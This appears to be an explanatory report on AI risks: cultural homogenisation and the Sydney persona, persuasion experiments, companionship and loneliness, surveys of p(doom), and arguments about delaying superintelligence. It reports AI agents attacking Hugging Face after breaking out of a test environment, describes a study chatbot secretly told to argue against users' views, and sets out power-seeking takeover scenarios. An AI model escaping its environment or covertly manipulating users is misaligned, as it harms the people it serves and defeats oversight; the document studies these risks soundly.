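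Until now, every part of culture has depended on human minds, because somebody had to think of an idea, remember it and care enough to repeat it. This favoured ideas that people found useful or at least attractive. It also limited the harm an idea could do, since one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American sect that requires celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. This filter was never very good, and it let through foot-binding, duelling and several murderous ideologies, though these also needed living people to keep them going.

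AI can write a story, recommend it to readers, summarise it for others and later learn from the result, without any person liking it. Printing presses and cameras never did all of this. Kulveit and colleagues fear that culture will come to favour whatever AI systems can easily understand and pass on, whether or not it is good for people.

Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies then took on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their products to keep it from appearing, so people could still suppress a machine-made personality they disliked.

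### How machines could tip the balance

Some invented numbers show how an idea that people tend to drop could spread anyway. Suppose it loses 5 percent of its following in each round when people retell it, and gains 10 percent when machines do. If machines carry a share m of all transmission, its following changes in each round by a factor of

(1 − m) × 0.95 + m × 1.10 = 0.95 + 0.15m

This is greater than 1 when m is greater than one third. An idea that starts with 1,000 followers would fare as follows.

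| Share carried by machines | Change per round | Followers after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5% | 77 |
| 20% | −2% | 364 |
| One third | 0 | 1,000 |
| 50% | +2.5% | about 3,400 |

People's tastes are the same in every row. The idea spreads in the last row only because people do less of the retelling. If people disliked it more, so that it lost 20 percent per round when they retold it, machines would have to do more than two thirds of the retelling before it spread.

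In reality the two rates would not stay fixed. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, so machines often pass on what people already like. People also learn, as they learned to recognise spam. Kulveit and colleagues call such defences cultural "antibodies" and worry that AI will produce new variants faster than people can develop defences against them.

The same mechanism can spread good ideas. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to solve a problem from earlier players, some of them machines. The machines had found better strategies, and people preferred to learn from them. In the lineages that lasted, every human player in the final generation had learned, directly or through others, from a machine in the first generation. This happened under fairly narrow conditions,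 where people found it hard to discover the strategy themselves but could still learn it from someone else.

### More uniform writing and thought

AI makes writing styles more alike. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories and political speeches, and had three language models rewrite thousands of human-written texts. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), rewriting reduced the variation in how complex the texts were by 21 to 50 percent. It also made software about six percentage points worse at guessing an author's personal characteristics. The meaning seemed to survive in the 87 percent of cases with a similarity score above 0.95.

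An edited essay can score as very similar to the original, though, even when an important point has changed. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, together with an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had been small and varied, while the models made larger changes, and mostly the same ones. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for these cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, nearly reversed this by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

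Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, a chatbot to use as they liked. Neutral essays were nearly 70 percent more common among those who let it write much of the text, and these people more often felt that the essay wasn't in their own voice. But participants chose how much to rely on the chatbot, and 12 of the 55 refused to let it write anything. People without a firm opinion about money may be more willing to delegate, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the neutrality came from the chatbot.

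Uniformity may also weaken particular traditions. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and others (2025) in which AI suggestions pushed Indian writers towards Western styles.

The evidence that people's ideas are becoming more alike is weaker. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who created things with AI. They found a small but statistically significant loss of variety in meaning, mainly in tasks that left less freedom. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined programs that people submitted to contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The strategies for solving the problems did not become more alike, but the code did. For example, more and more contestants used 42 as the starting value for their random numbers. The number is an old programmers'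 joke from a Douglas Adams novel, which language models probably learned from people and now repeat to them.

Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the answers fell into two groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that answers to the same question always resemble one another, and that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. These objections do not account for all of the similarity.

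Computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California argue that such uniformity could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and its ability to adapt, as Grimmett reports in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*. That is plausible, because a society that needs a new idea is more likely to find one if its members think differently. But the researchers' article is an opinion paper, and the loss of variety in ideas measured so far is small.

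### Persuasion by AI

AI is now more persuasive than expert human persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

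AI seems to have been more persuasive than the human debaters because it wrote more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. AI also influenced behaviour as well as opinions. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour.

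In these experiments, however, researchers paid people to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, wanted to know what happens when nobody has to. They built a chatbot with the usual features and let people get used to it for four weeks. Then they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for eight weeks:

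- One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
- Another group's chatbot had no such instructions.
- The last group also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the campaign would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21.

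The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did encounter its arguments shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users also rated this chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

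This result eases the fear that a company could secretly push one opinion on millions of people, although a company could train its model to be persuasive, which Velez and colleagues did not do. It is weaker evidence against the cultural argument, because machines must carry more than a third of transmission in the invented example, and this chatbot supplied very little of what its users heard about basic income. If AI came to write most of the news, lessons and entertainment people encountered, it could promote a view without waiting for a relevant conversation.

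### Companionship and human ties

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and about 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship. At least about 26 percent must therefore have had both, so at least roughly four in five of those who had used AI as a companion also had a strong in-person friendship.

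People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warn that they can't tell why. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI may make people lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both.

Studies that follow the same people over time give slightly better evidence of whether chatbots increase loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and this may in turn have deepened their loneliness, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. But participants chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, so the study cannot establish that chatbots made them lonelier. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment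 and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, though three weeks may be too short for such an effect to appear.

A larger experiment suggests that AI may displace human contact even when people aren't seeking companionship from it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users, 84 percent of whom used it mainly for productivity, to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also had more in-person contact with others. Some participants in this group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally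 have put to a chatbot.

The effect is small, and people who know they have given up AI may look for improvements. Their mood and wider well-being did not change. Still, the result makes sense, because asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet is often also an excuse to talk, and people lose that excuse when a chatbot fixes it for them.

### Purpose and self-government

Some people fear for culture even if AI turns out to be kind. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation in San Francisco with an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome but thought it much better than extinction. Teslo found that many people in the city regard such a "handover" to a benevolent AI as one of the better futures.

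She doubts that it should be called a success. People might live in comfort, but they would no longer decide where their civilisation was going, and she can't see what democracy would mean in such a world or when most of humanity would have agreed to live in it. She also has found no satisfying explanation of how people would remain useful to one another once machines had permanently taken over their work.

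The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that. They also disagree about what self-government is for. If it is only a means to good decisions, it makes sense to leave those decisions to a better decision-maker, as a patient leaves an operation to the surgeon. But a patient can refuse the next operation, and a permanent handover would take that choice away from everyone, including people not yet born.

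Teslo's conversations and essays show that some people building AI hold this view, but not how many. She says she doesn't know whether a handover will happen. Her worry about usefulness may also be too gloomy. People still play chess decades after computers beat the world champion, and most parents don't need to be the best in the world at raising children to find it worthwhile. The philosopher Shannon Vallor dislikes the word "superhuman" partly because it reduces people to the tasks they perform. Zhao and colleagues' study offers Teslo faint support. Two weeks after their break from AI ended, participants felt more competent and more in charge of their own lives than the control group did, although no such difference had appeared when the break ended.

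### From these harms to a hostile culture

More uniform prose and slightly lonelier users are very far from a culture permanently hostile to human flourishing. Such a culture would require AI systems to deliver most of what people read and hear, and to keep spreading harmful ideas after people had noticed the harm. Those ideas would also have to survive even after ruining their followers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would make this last condition easier to meet, because an ideology that AI systems maintain and spread would no longer depend on its human believers doing well.

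Teslo mentions a small group of people who would welcome humanity's replacement by machines, and quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that calls people "a bootloader" for what comes next. Such ideas have remained rare, but the fear is that a machine-run culture could make them common.

Even then, people who disliked the result could switch off the machines, unless they had also lost control of the companies and governments that run them. The cultural danger is therefore existential mainly when combined with the economic and political dangers. Nobody has observed this combination, and none of the experiments tests it.

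Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors had, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture as a whole could likewise be livelier than ever but have little influence on what happens.

### Earlier media and human adaptation

People have had similar fears about printing, broadcasting and the internet. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) explains that Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) compare large models to the printing press, markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise what people know, rather than to minds with plans of their own. On this view, AI may change culture profoundly without taking it away from us.

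AI also gives more people access to culture. A reader in Hungary can get a passable translation of a Korean novel that no Hungarian publisher would publish, and a teenager without a piano teacher can ask why a chord sounds sad. People also choose among AI systems, as *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out, so human taste still influences how those systems develop. Users had this kind of influence when they grew less keen on Velez and colleagues' biased chatbot. It doesn't always benefit people, since users have also given high ratings to conversations that may have distorted their judgement.

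The history of earlier media supports the claim that people adapt, but not that they adapt quickly. The *Malleus Maleficarum*, a witch-hunting manual, was an early success of the printing press, and witch trials continued into the eighteenth century. The internet's record is mixed. The World Happiness Report (2026) links online communication, news and learning with higher life satisfaction, and social media and gaming with lower satisfaction. Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, which publishes the report, adds that internet use becomes more harmful as social media spreads among a person's peers. If people were simply getting used to the internet, one might expect the opposite, although these findings are only correlations.

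The comparison with printing is a good reason to doubt that AI must ruin culture. It is a weaker answer to the worry about how fast AI is spreading. People had centuries to get used to printing, while chatbots went from a novelty to more than a billion users in a few years.

### What a halt would leave untouched

Halting the development of more capable systems would do little about the harms that researchers have measured so far. Sourati and colleagues found more uniform writing with GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion by models that companies had already released, and Zhao and colleagues studied people taking a break from ordinary chatbots. People could keep using all of these systems unless governments also withdrew them.

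Use of AI could even keep growing. In the invented example, the idea spreads because machines do more of the transmitting, which doesn't require them to become more capable. Other measures would address the problem more directly. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly ask chatbots the same questions to detect when their answers become more political. Designers could make writing tools that suggest less, and legislators could set rules for companion apps aimed at children.

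A halt would matter more for the larger fears. People can't hand humanity's future to a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and AI that remained worse than people at much creative and intellectual work would be less likely to push them out of their own culture. A halt would also give people time to learn to live with the systems they already have.

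## How probable researchers think catastrophe is

A person's *p(doom)* is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as a half-joke among AI researchers, but by September 2026 journalists were explaining it to the general public, as Scribner (2026) did in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Published figures range from almost zero to near certainty. Some of this spread reflects real disagreement about the dangers, but much of it comes from people answering different questions.

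### What a p(doom) leaves out

Someone who gives only a p(doom) of 10 percent has not said what counts as doom, by when it would happen, or whether they assume AI development continues.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, gave estimates in *My views on "doom"* (2023) that vary widely with the event in question. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, the chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20 percent, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in that time at 46 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collects well-known people's estimates, lists Christiano at 46 percent, but it could just as fairly have listed him at 20.

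The deadline can matter even more. Suppose that, at the end of 2026, one researcher puts the risk at 10 percent within ten years and another puts it at 10 percent by the end of 2100. If both think the risk is the same every year, the first estimate works out to about 1.05 percent a year and the second to about 0.14 percent, roughly a sevenfold difference.

| Estimate | Risk per year | Risk by the end of 2036 | Risk by the end of 2100 |
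|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 1.05% | 10% | 54% |
| 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 1.4% | 10% |

Few people think the risk is constant. Someone who expects superintelligence in the early 2030s may believe nearly all the danger falls in the next decade, in which case both estimates could describe the same opinion.

Estimates also depend on what people expect governments and companies to do. Suppose a researcher thinks a superintelligence would have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but sees only a 25 percent chance that anyone will be allowed to build one. Her p(doom) is 10 percent, but it would be 40 percent if she assumed that development goes ahead. The organisers of a public event at Harvard added the word "unimpeded" to a question about AI and extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent range. *Views on AI Existential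 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording as one possible reason for the high figure. Another is that people who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

### Surveys that asked for a probability

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey of this kind, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports that 1,321 researchers answered one wording of the question about the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

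The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. For example, if five people answer 1, 2, 5, 20 and 53 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 16.2 percent. Neither figure describes a typical opinion very well when people disagree this much.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines all reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the survey question also covered disempowerment, so their estimates for extinction alone may well have been lower.

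Grace and colleagues gave other randomly chosen groups slightly different questions. One asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. These are a subset of the catastrophes in the first version, so they cannot be more probable, yet the median estimate was higher, at 10 percent. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

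Another result suggests that many people choose a small round number without much calculation. When asked how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, the median respondent put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the last two surveys, the date by which respondents saw an even chance of AI outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. One would expect such a large change to affect estimates of the danger, at least among people who think time to prepare matters.

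*Superforecasters*, people who have done unusually well at predicting political and economic events, have given much lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report a median of 0.38 percent among 88 superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, took a different approach in May and June 2026. It asked its panel to imagine two worlds in 2030. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant, and in the other it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people within five years:

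| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This differs from an existential catastrophe, since an AI that took permanent control without killing many people would not count here. But comparing the columns shows that much of the risk these experts see depends on how fast AI advances. The median expert attributes about two thirds of the century's risk of such a catastrophe to AI in the rapid world, and about 30 percent in the slow world.

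A single estimate also depends on how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, reports that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance and slow progress 28 percent, though a commenter argues that the institute misreported these answers. If we accept the reported figures and assume a 5 percent risk for progress between slow and rapid, the risk by 2100 is 0.28 × 2 + 0.49 × 5 + 0.23 × 10, or roughly 5 percent.

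People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The question didn't mention AI, so the estimates include other risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. People rarely join this field unless they already think the danger is serious, so the result is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

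| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment; no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through people's inability to control AI | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
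| Existential-risk specialists, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

All of these surveys closed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so they cannot show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

### What researchers worry about and want

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), at University College London, thought asking for probabilities was the wrong approach. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* they surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses.

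The 3.4 percent is a narrow count. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0 percent of answers) and disempowerment (1.0 percent). O'Donovan and colleagues could file an answer under up to three headings, so these categories can overlap, but together they cover at most 8.4 percent of answers. Extinction and loss of control were not most researchers' main worry in 2024.

This result is consistent with the median of 5 percent, because a researcher may put the risk of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 2023 survey found much the same order of concerns across 11 scenarios. About 86 percent of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by an AI with badly set goals ranked seventh.

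O'Donovan and colleagues still object to the 2023 survey because AI Impacts, the organisation behind it, focuses on existential risk, and because they think its questions treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* treats researchers' answers as evidence of their present concerns, not as reliable predictions. Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argues in the organisation's *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. In 2023 the team paid participants and revealed little about the subject in advance, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. About 15 percent of those contacted took part, compared with 7.6 percent in the London survey, which did not pay participants. Only about one in ten participants in the 2023 survey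 had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. The sample therefore does not seem to consist mainly of campaigners, though many participants were guessing about something they had hardly considered.

A high estimate of the risk does not always lead people to want slower AI progress. In the 2023 survey, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, but when asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 35 percent chose a slower one and 39 percent a faster one. However, 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

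Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is not directly comparable with the 35 percent of 2023, when researchers chose among five speeds, none of them a complete stop. The majority could reflect the alarming events of the summer or a sample that happened to include many worried people. Without details of the sample and the exact question, the figure is weak evidence of what the field as a whole wants.

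### Personal estimates in autumn 2026

In September 2026, several researchers at leading companies gave their own estimates. Jacob Coxon prompted these by resigning from Anthropic and writing, without giving a probability, that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026).

Hubinger, Coxon's former colleague at Anthropic, was more specific, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Common Dreams reports that he considers the risk from present models low and that his warning applies if AI continues to develop. His estimate is still very high for one that covers only extinction within a decade. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction at only 3 percent over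 nearly eight decades.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI leading to human extinction at 10 percent or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. This seems similar to Hubinger's estimate, but Nanda's estimate for the next ten years could be much lower if he was thinking of the whole century. Christiano did not give a number this time, but Chivers (2026) quotes him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* as speaking of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

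These statements show that serious worry exists inside the companies, but not how common it is. Unworried researchers had less reason to speak up that week. Public statements may also understate the worry, because Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

The range is even wider among better-known people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun at less than 0.01 percent, Hinton at 10 to 20, Bengio at 20, Amodei at 10 to 25, Yudkowsky at more than 95 and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9. It warns that they do not all mean the same thing by "doom". But LeCun and Yudkowsky would be far apart under any definition, because they disagree about how AI systems will behave.

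### Why the answers differ so much

Disagreements about each link in an argument compound, so people can reach very different totals. In the four-link argument for a halt, a probability of 80 percent per link gives a total of 41 percent, 50 percent gives about 6 percent, and 20 percent gives less than 0.2 percent.

The format of a question can affect the answers more than people's opinions do. Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI, and the answers were lower by a factor of almost a million when the question included examples of the odds of rare events than when it did not. People who answer in percentages may think of 1 percent as the smallest sensible answer, while those who have just seen odds of one in several million have a different idea of what counts as small. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people and may be less influenced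 by the format. But in the 2023 survey, those who had thought more about AI risks, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates.

Experts can give inconsistent answers to nearly identical questions. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of doing the same for every *occupation* only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording and order of the questions.

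In another survey of AI experts, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may convince people who study them, or worried people may seek them out while others find them far-fetched and stop reading. In the London survey, 5 percent of those who thought human-level general AI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not, which fits either explanation. To separate the two, researchers would have to teach the arguments to a random selection of experts and see whether their estimates changed.

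It is also unclear whose expertise should count most. AI researchers know the technology, but they are not trained forecasters, and at least one of their important predictions was much too slow. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI has already solved such problems. Superforecasters generally have a better record, but mainly on questions about familiar kinds of events that were settled within a few years.

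### Whether guesses are worth having

Hinton has said, with good reason, that numbers like his are guesses. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but researchers have no record of earlier civilisations that built a superintelligence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found especially large disagreement about risks such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, and notes that such estimates are hard to calibrate without historical rates. Averaging many guesses cancels out individual errors, but it does not remove an error that most people share.

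A guess can still have reasons that others can examine. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk by 2070 in six steps, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act with advanced skills: 65 percent.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
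3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use: 40 percent.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage: 65 percent.
5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity: 40 percent.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 percent. Critics can point to the step they dispute. Someone who thinks the third step deserves 80 percent gets about 10 percent if everything else stays the same. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 percent. The result is no more certain than the guesses that go into it. It may also be too low, because people tend to assign too low a probability to each step in a long chain and may overlook routes to disaster that skip some of the steps.

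The best argument for using such rough probabilities is that any decision about a risk assumes one, even if nobody states it. A minister who refuses to estimate the risk of a flood must still decide whether to build a dyke, and if he doesn't build it, he is treating the risk as too small to justify the cost. Using vague words instead of numbers can also hide disagreement. One reader may take Christiano's "meaningful risk" to mean 1 percent and another 30 percent, without either noticing the difference.

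It makes more sense to check whether a decision would change within the range of serious estimates. Letting outside experts inspect a powerful model before its release is a fairly small burden and seems worthwhile whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent. The case for a more burdensome measure, such as a worldwide halt, depends more on the size of the risk and on how much the measure would reduce it. For such a decision, a range for a stated event by a stated date reflects the uncertainty better than a figure like 16.2 percent, which implies a precision that nobody has.

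Forecasters can also be tested on questions that will be settled sooner. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. A single outcome would prove little, but dozens of them should show who predicts AI's effects well. Those forecasters' estimates of extinction risk would then deserve more attention, though skill at predicting regulations and accidents might not carry over to a catastrophe that has never happened.

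## Why the risk is said to justify slowing or stopping

People who want to delay superintelligence have to argue both that the risk of catastrophe is high and that extra time would lower it by enough to make up for what is lost by waiting. If the risk is 20 percent this year and will still be 20 percent next year, waiting only postpones it. Even most supporters of a ban need this argument, since few of them want the ban to be permanent.

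### What a year's delay must achieve

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If a safe superintelligence would end these deaths at once and an unsafe one would kill everybody, a year's delay would be better for people alive now only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

The exact condition is slightly easier to meet. Let p be the risk now, p′ the risk a year from now, and m the share of people who die in a year. Someone alive today survives an immediate launch with probability 1 − p and a launch next year with probability (1 − m)(1 − p′), so waiting is better if

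p − p′ > m(1 − p′)

If the risk is now 10 percent, it must fall by 0.68 percentage points. If it is 50 percent, it must fall by only 0.38, because about half of those who died during the wait would have died in the launch anyway.

Doubt about the benefits further reduces the fall in risk needed to justify a delay. If there is only an even chance that a safe superintelligence would end these deaths, the fall needed is about half as large. A larger fall is needed if people also hope for a better life, since they then lose more than survival by waiting.

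People who do not yet exist could matter far more than either. If extinction would also prevent the lives of a hundred times as many people as are alive today, and those lives count equally, then cutting the risk by even less than 0.01 percentage points would justify a year's delay. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because they think nobody is harmed by never being born. But anyone who accepts even a small part of it will tolerate much longer delays.

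Delay also endangers future generations, because nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity in the meantime. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI. In his model, humanity should launch AGI once waiting reduces the risk from AI by less than it adds in other risks. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he thinks selfish people who care about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

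### Bostrom's case for a short wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case against a long delay. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. He considers only the interests of people alive today.

He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People now have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching would therefore raise life expectancy if the risk of extinction, x, is below 97 percent, because (1 − x) × 1,400 is then greater than 40. This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions, and the table applies his formulas to some other assumptions.

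| Life after a successful launch | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 1,400 years, with each year counting 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| The same, but life is twice as good as now | 72% |

Many people would refuse a much smaller gamble. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Later versions of his model account for this risk aversion, which makes the best launch date somewhat later.

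Most people don't face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fixed fraction each year. If that fraction is 10 percent, the risk would be 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, to match the 40 years they have left on average. Only about 0.75 percent actually die in a year, because most people are not old, and his formula gives very different results for the two death rates.

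| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 30% | 3.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 90% | 15 months | 22 months |

Moderate progress in safety research justifies the longest delays to AI development. If the research achieves almost nothing, waiting is pointless, and if it progresses very quickly, a short delay is enough.

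The difference between eight months and eleven years in the 10 percent row comes entirely from the death rate. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. But the lower rate fits the next few years better, so Bostrom's figures probably exaggerate the harm of a delay that starts soon.

In a more elaborate version of his model, the best time to pause comes late. He argues that researchers can learn more once they have the finished system to examine and can use it to help them, although the easy discoveries will soon run out. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would also base the date on the results of safety tests. This is sensible if people can keep the finished system under control while they study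 it. The Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test environment, is a reason to doubt that they can.

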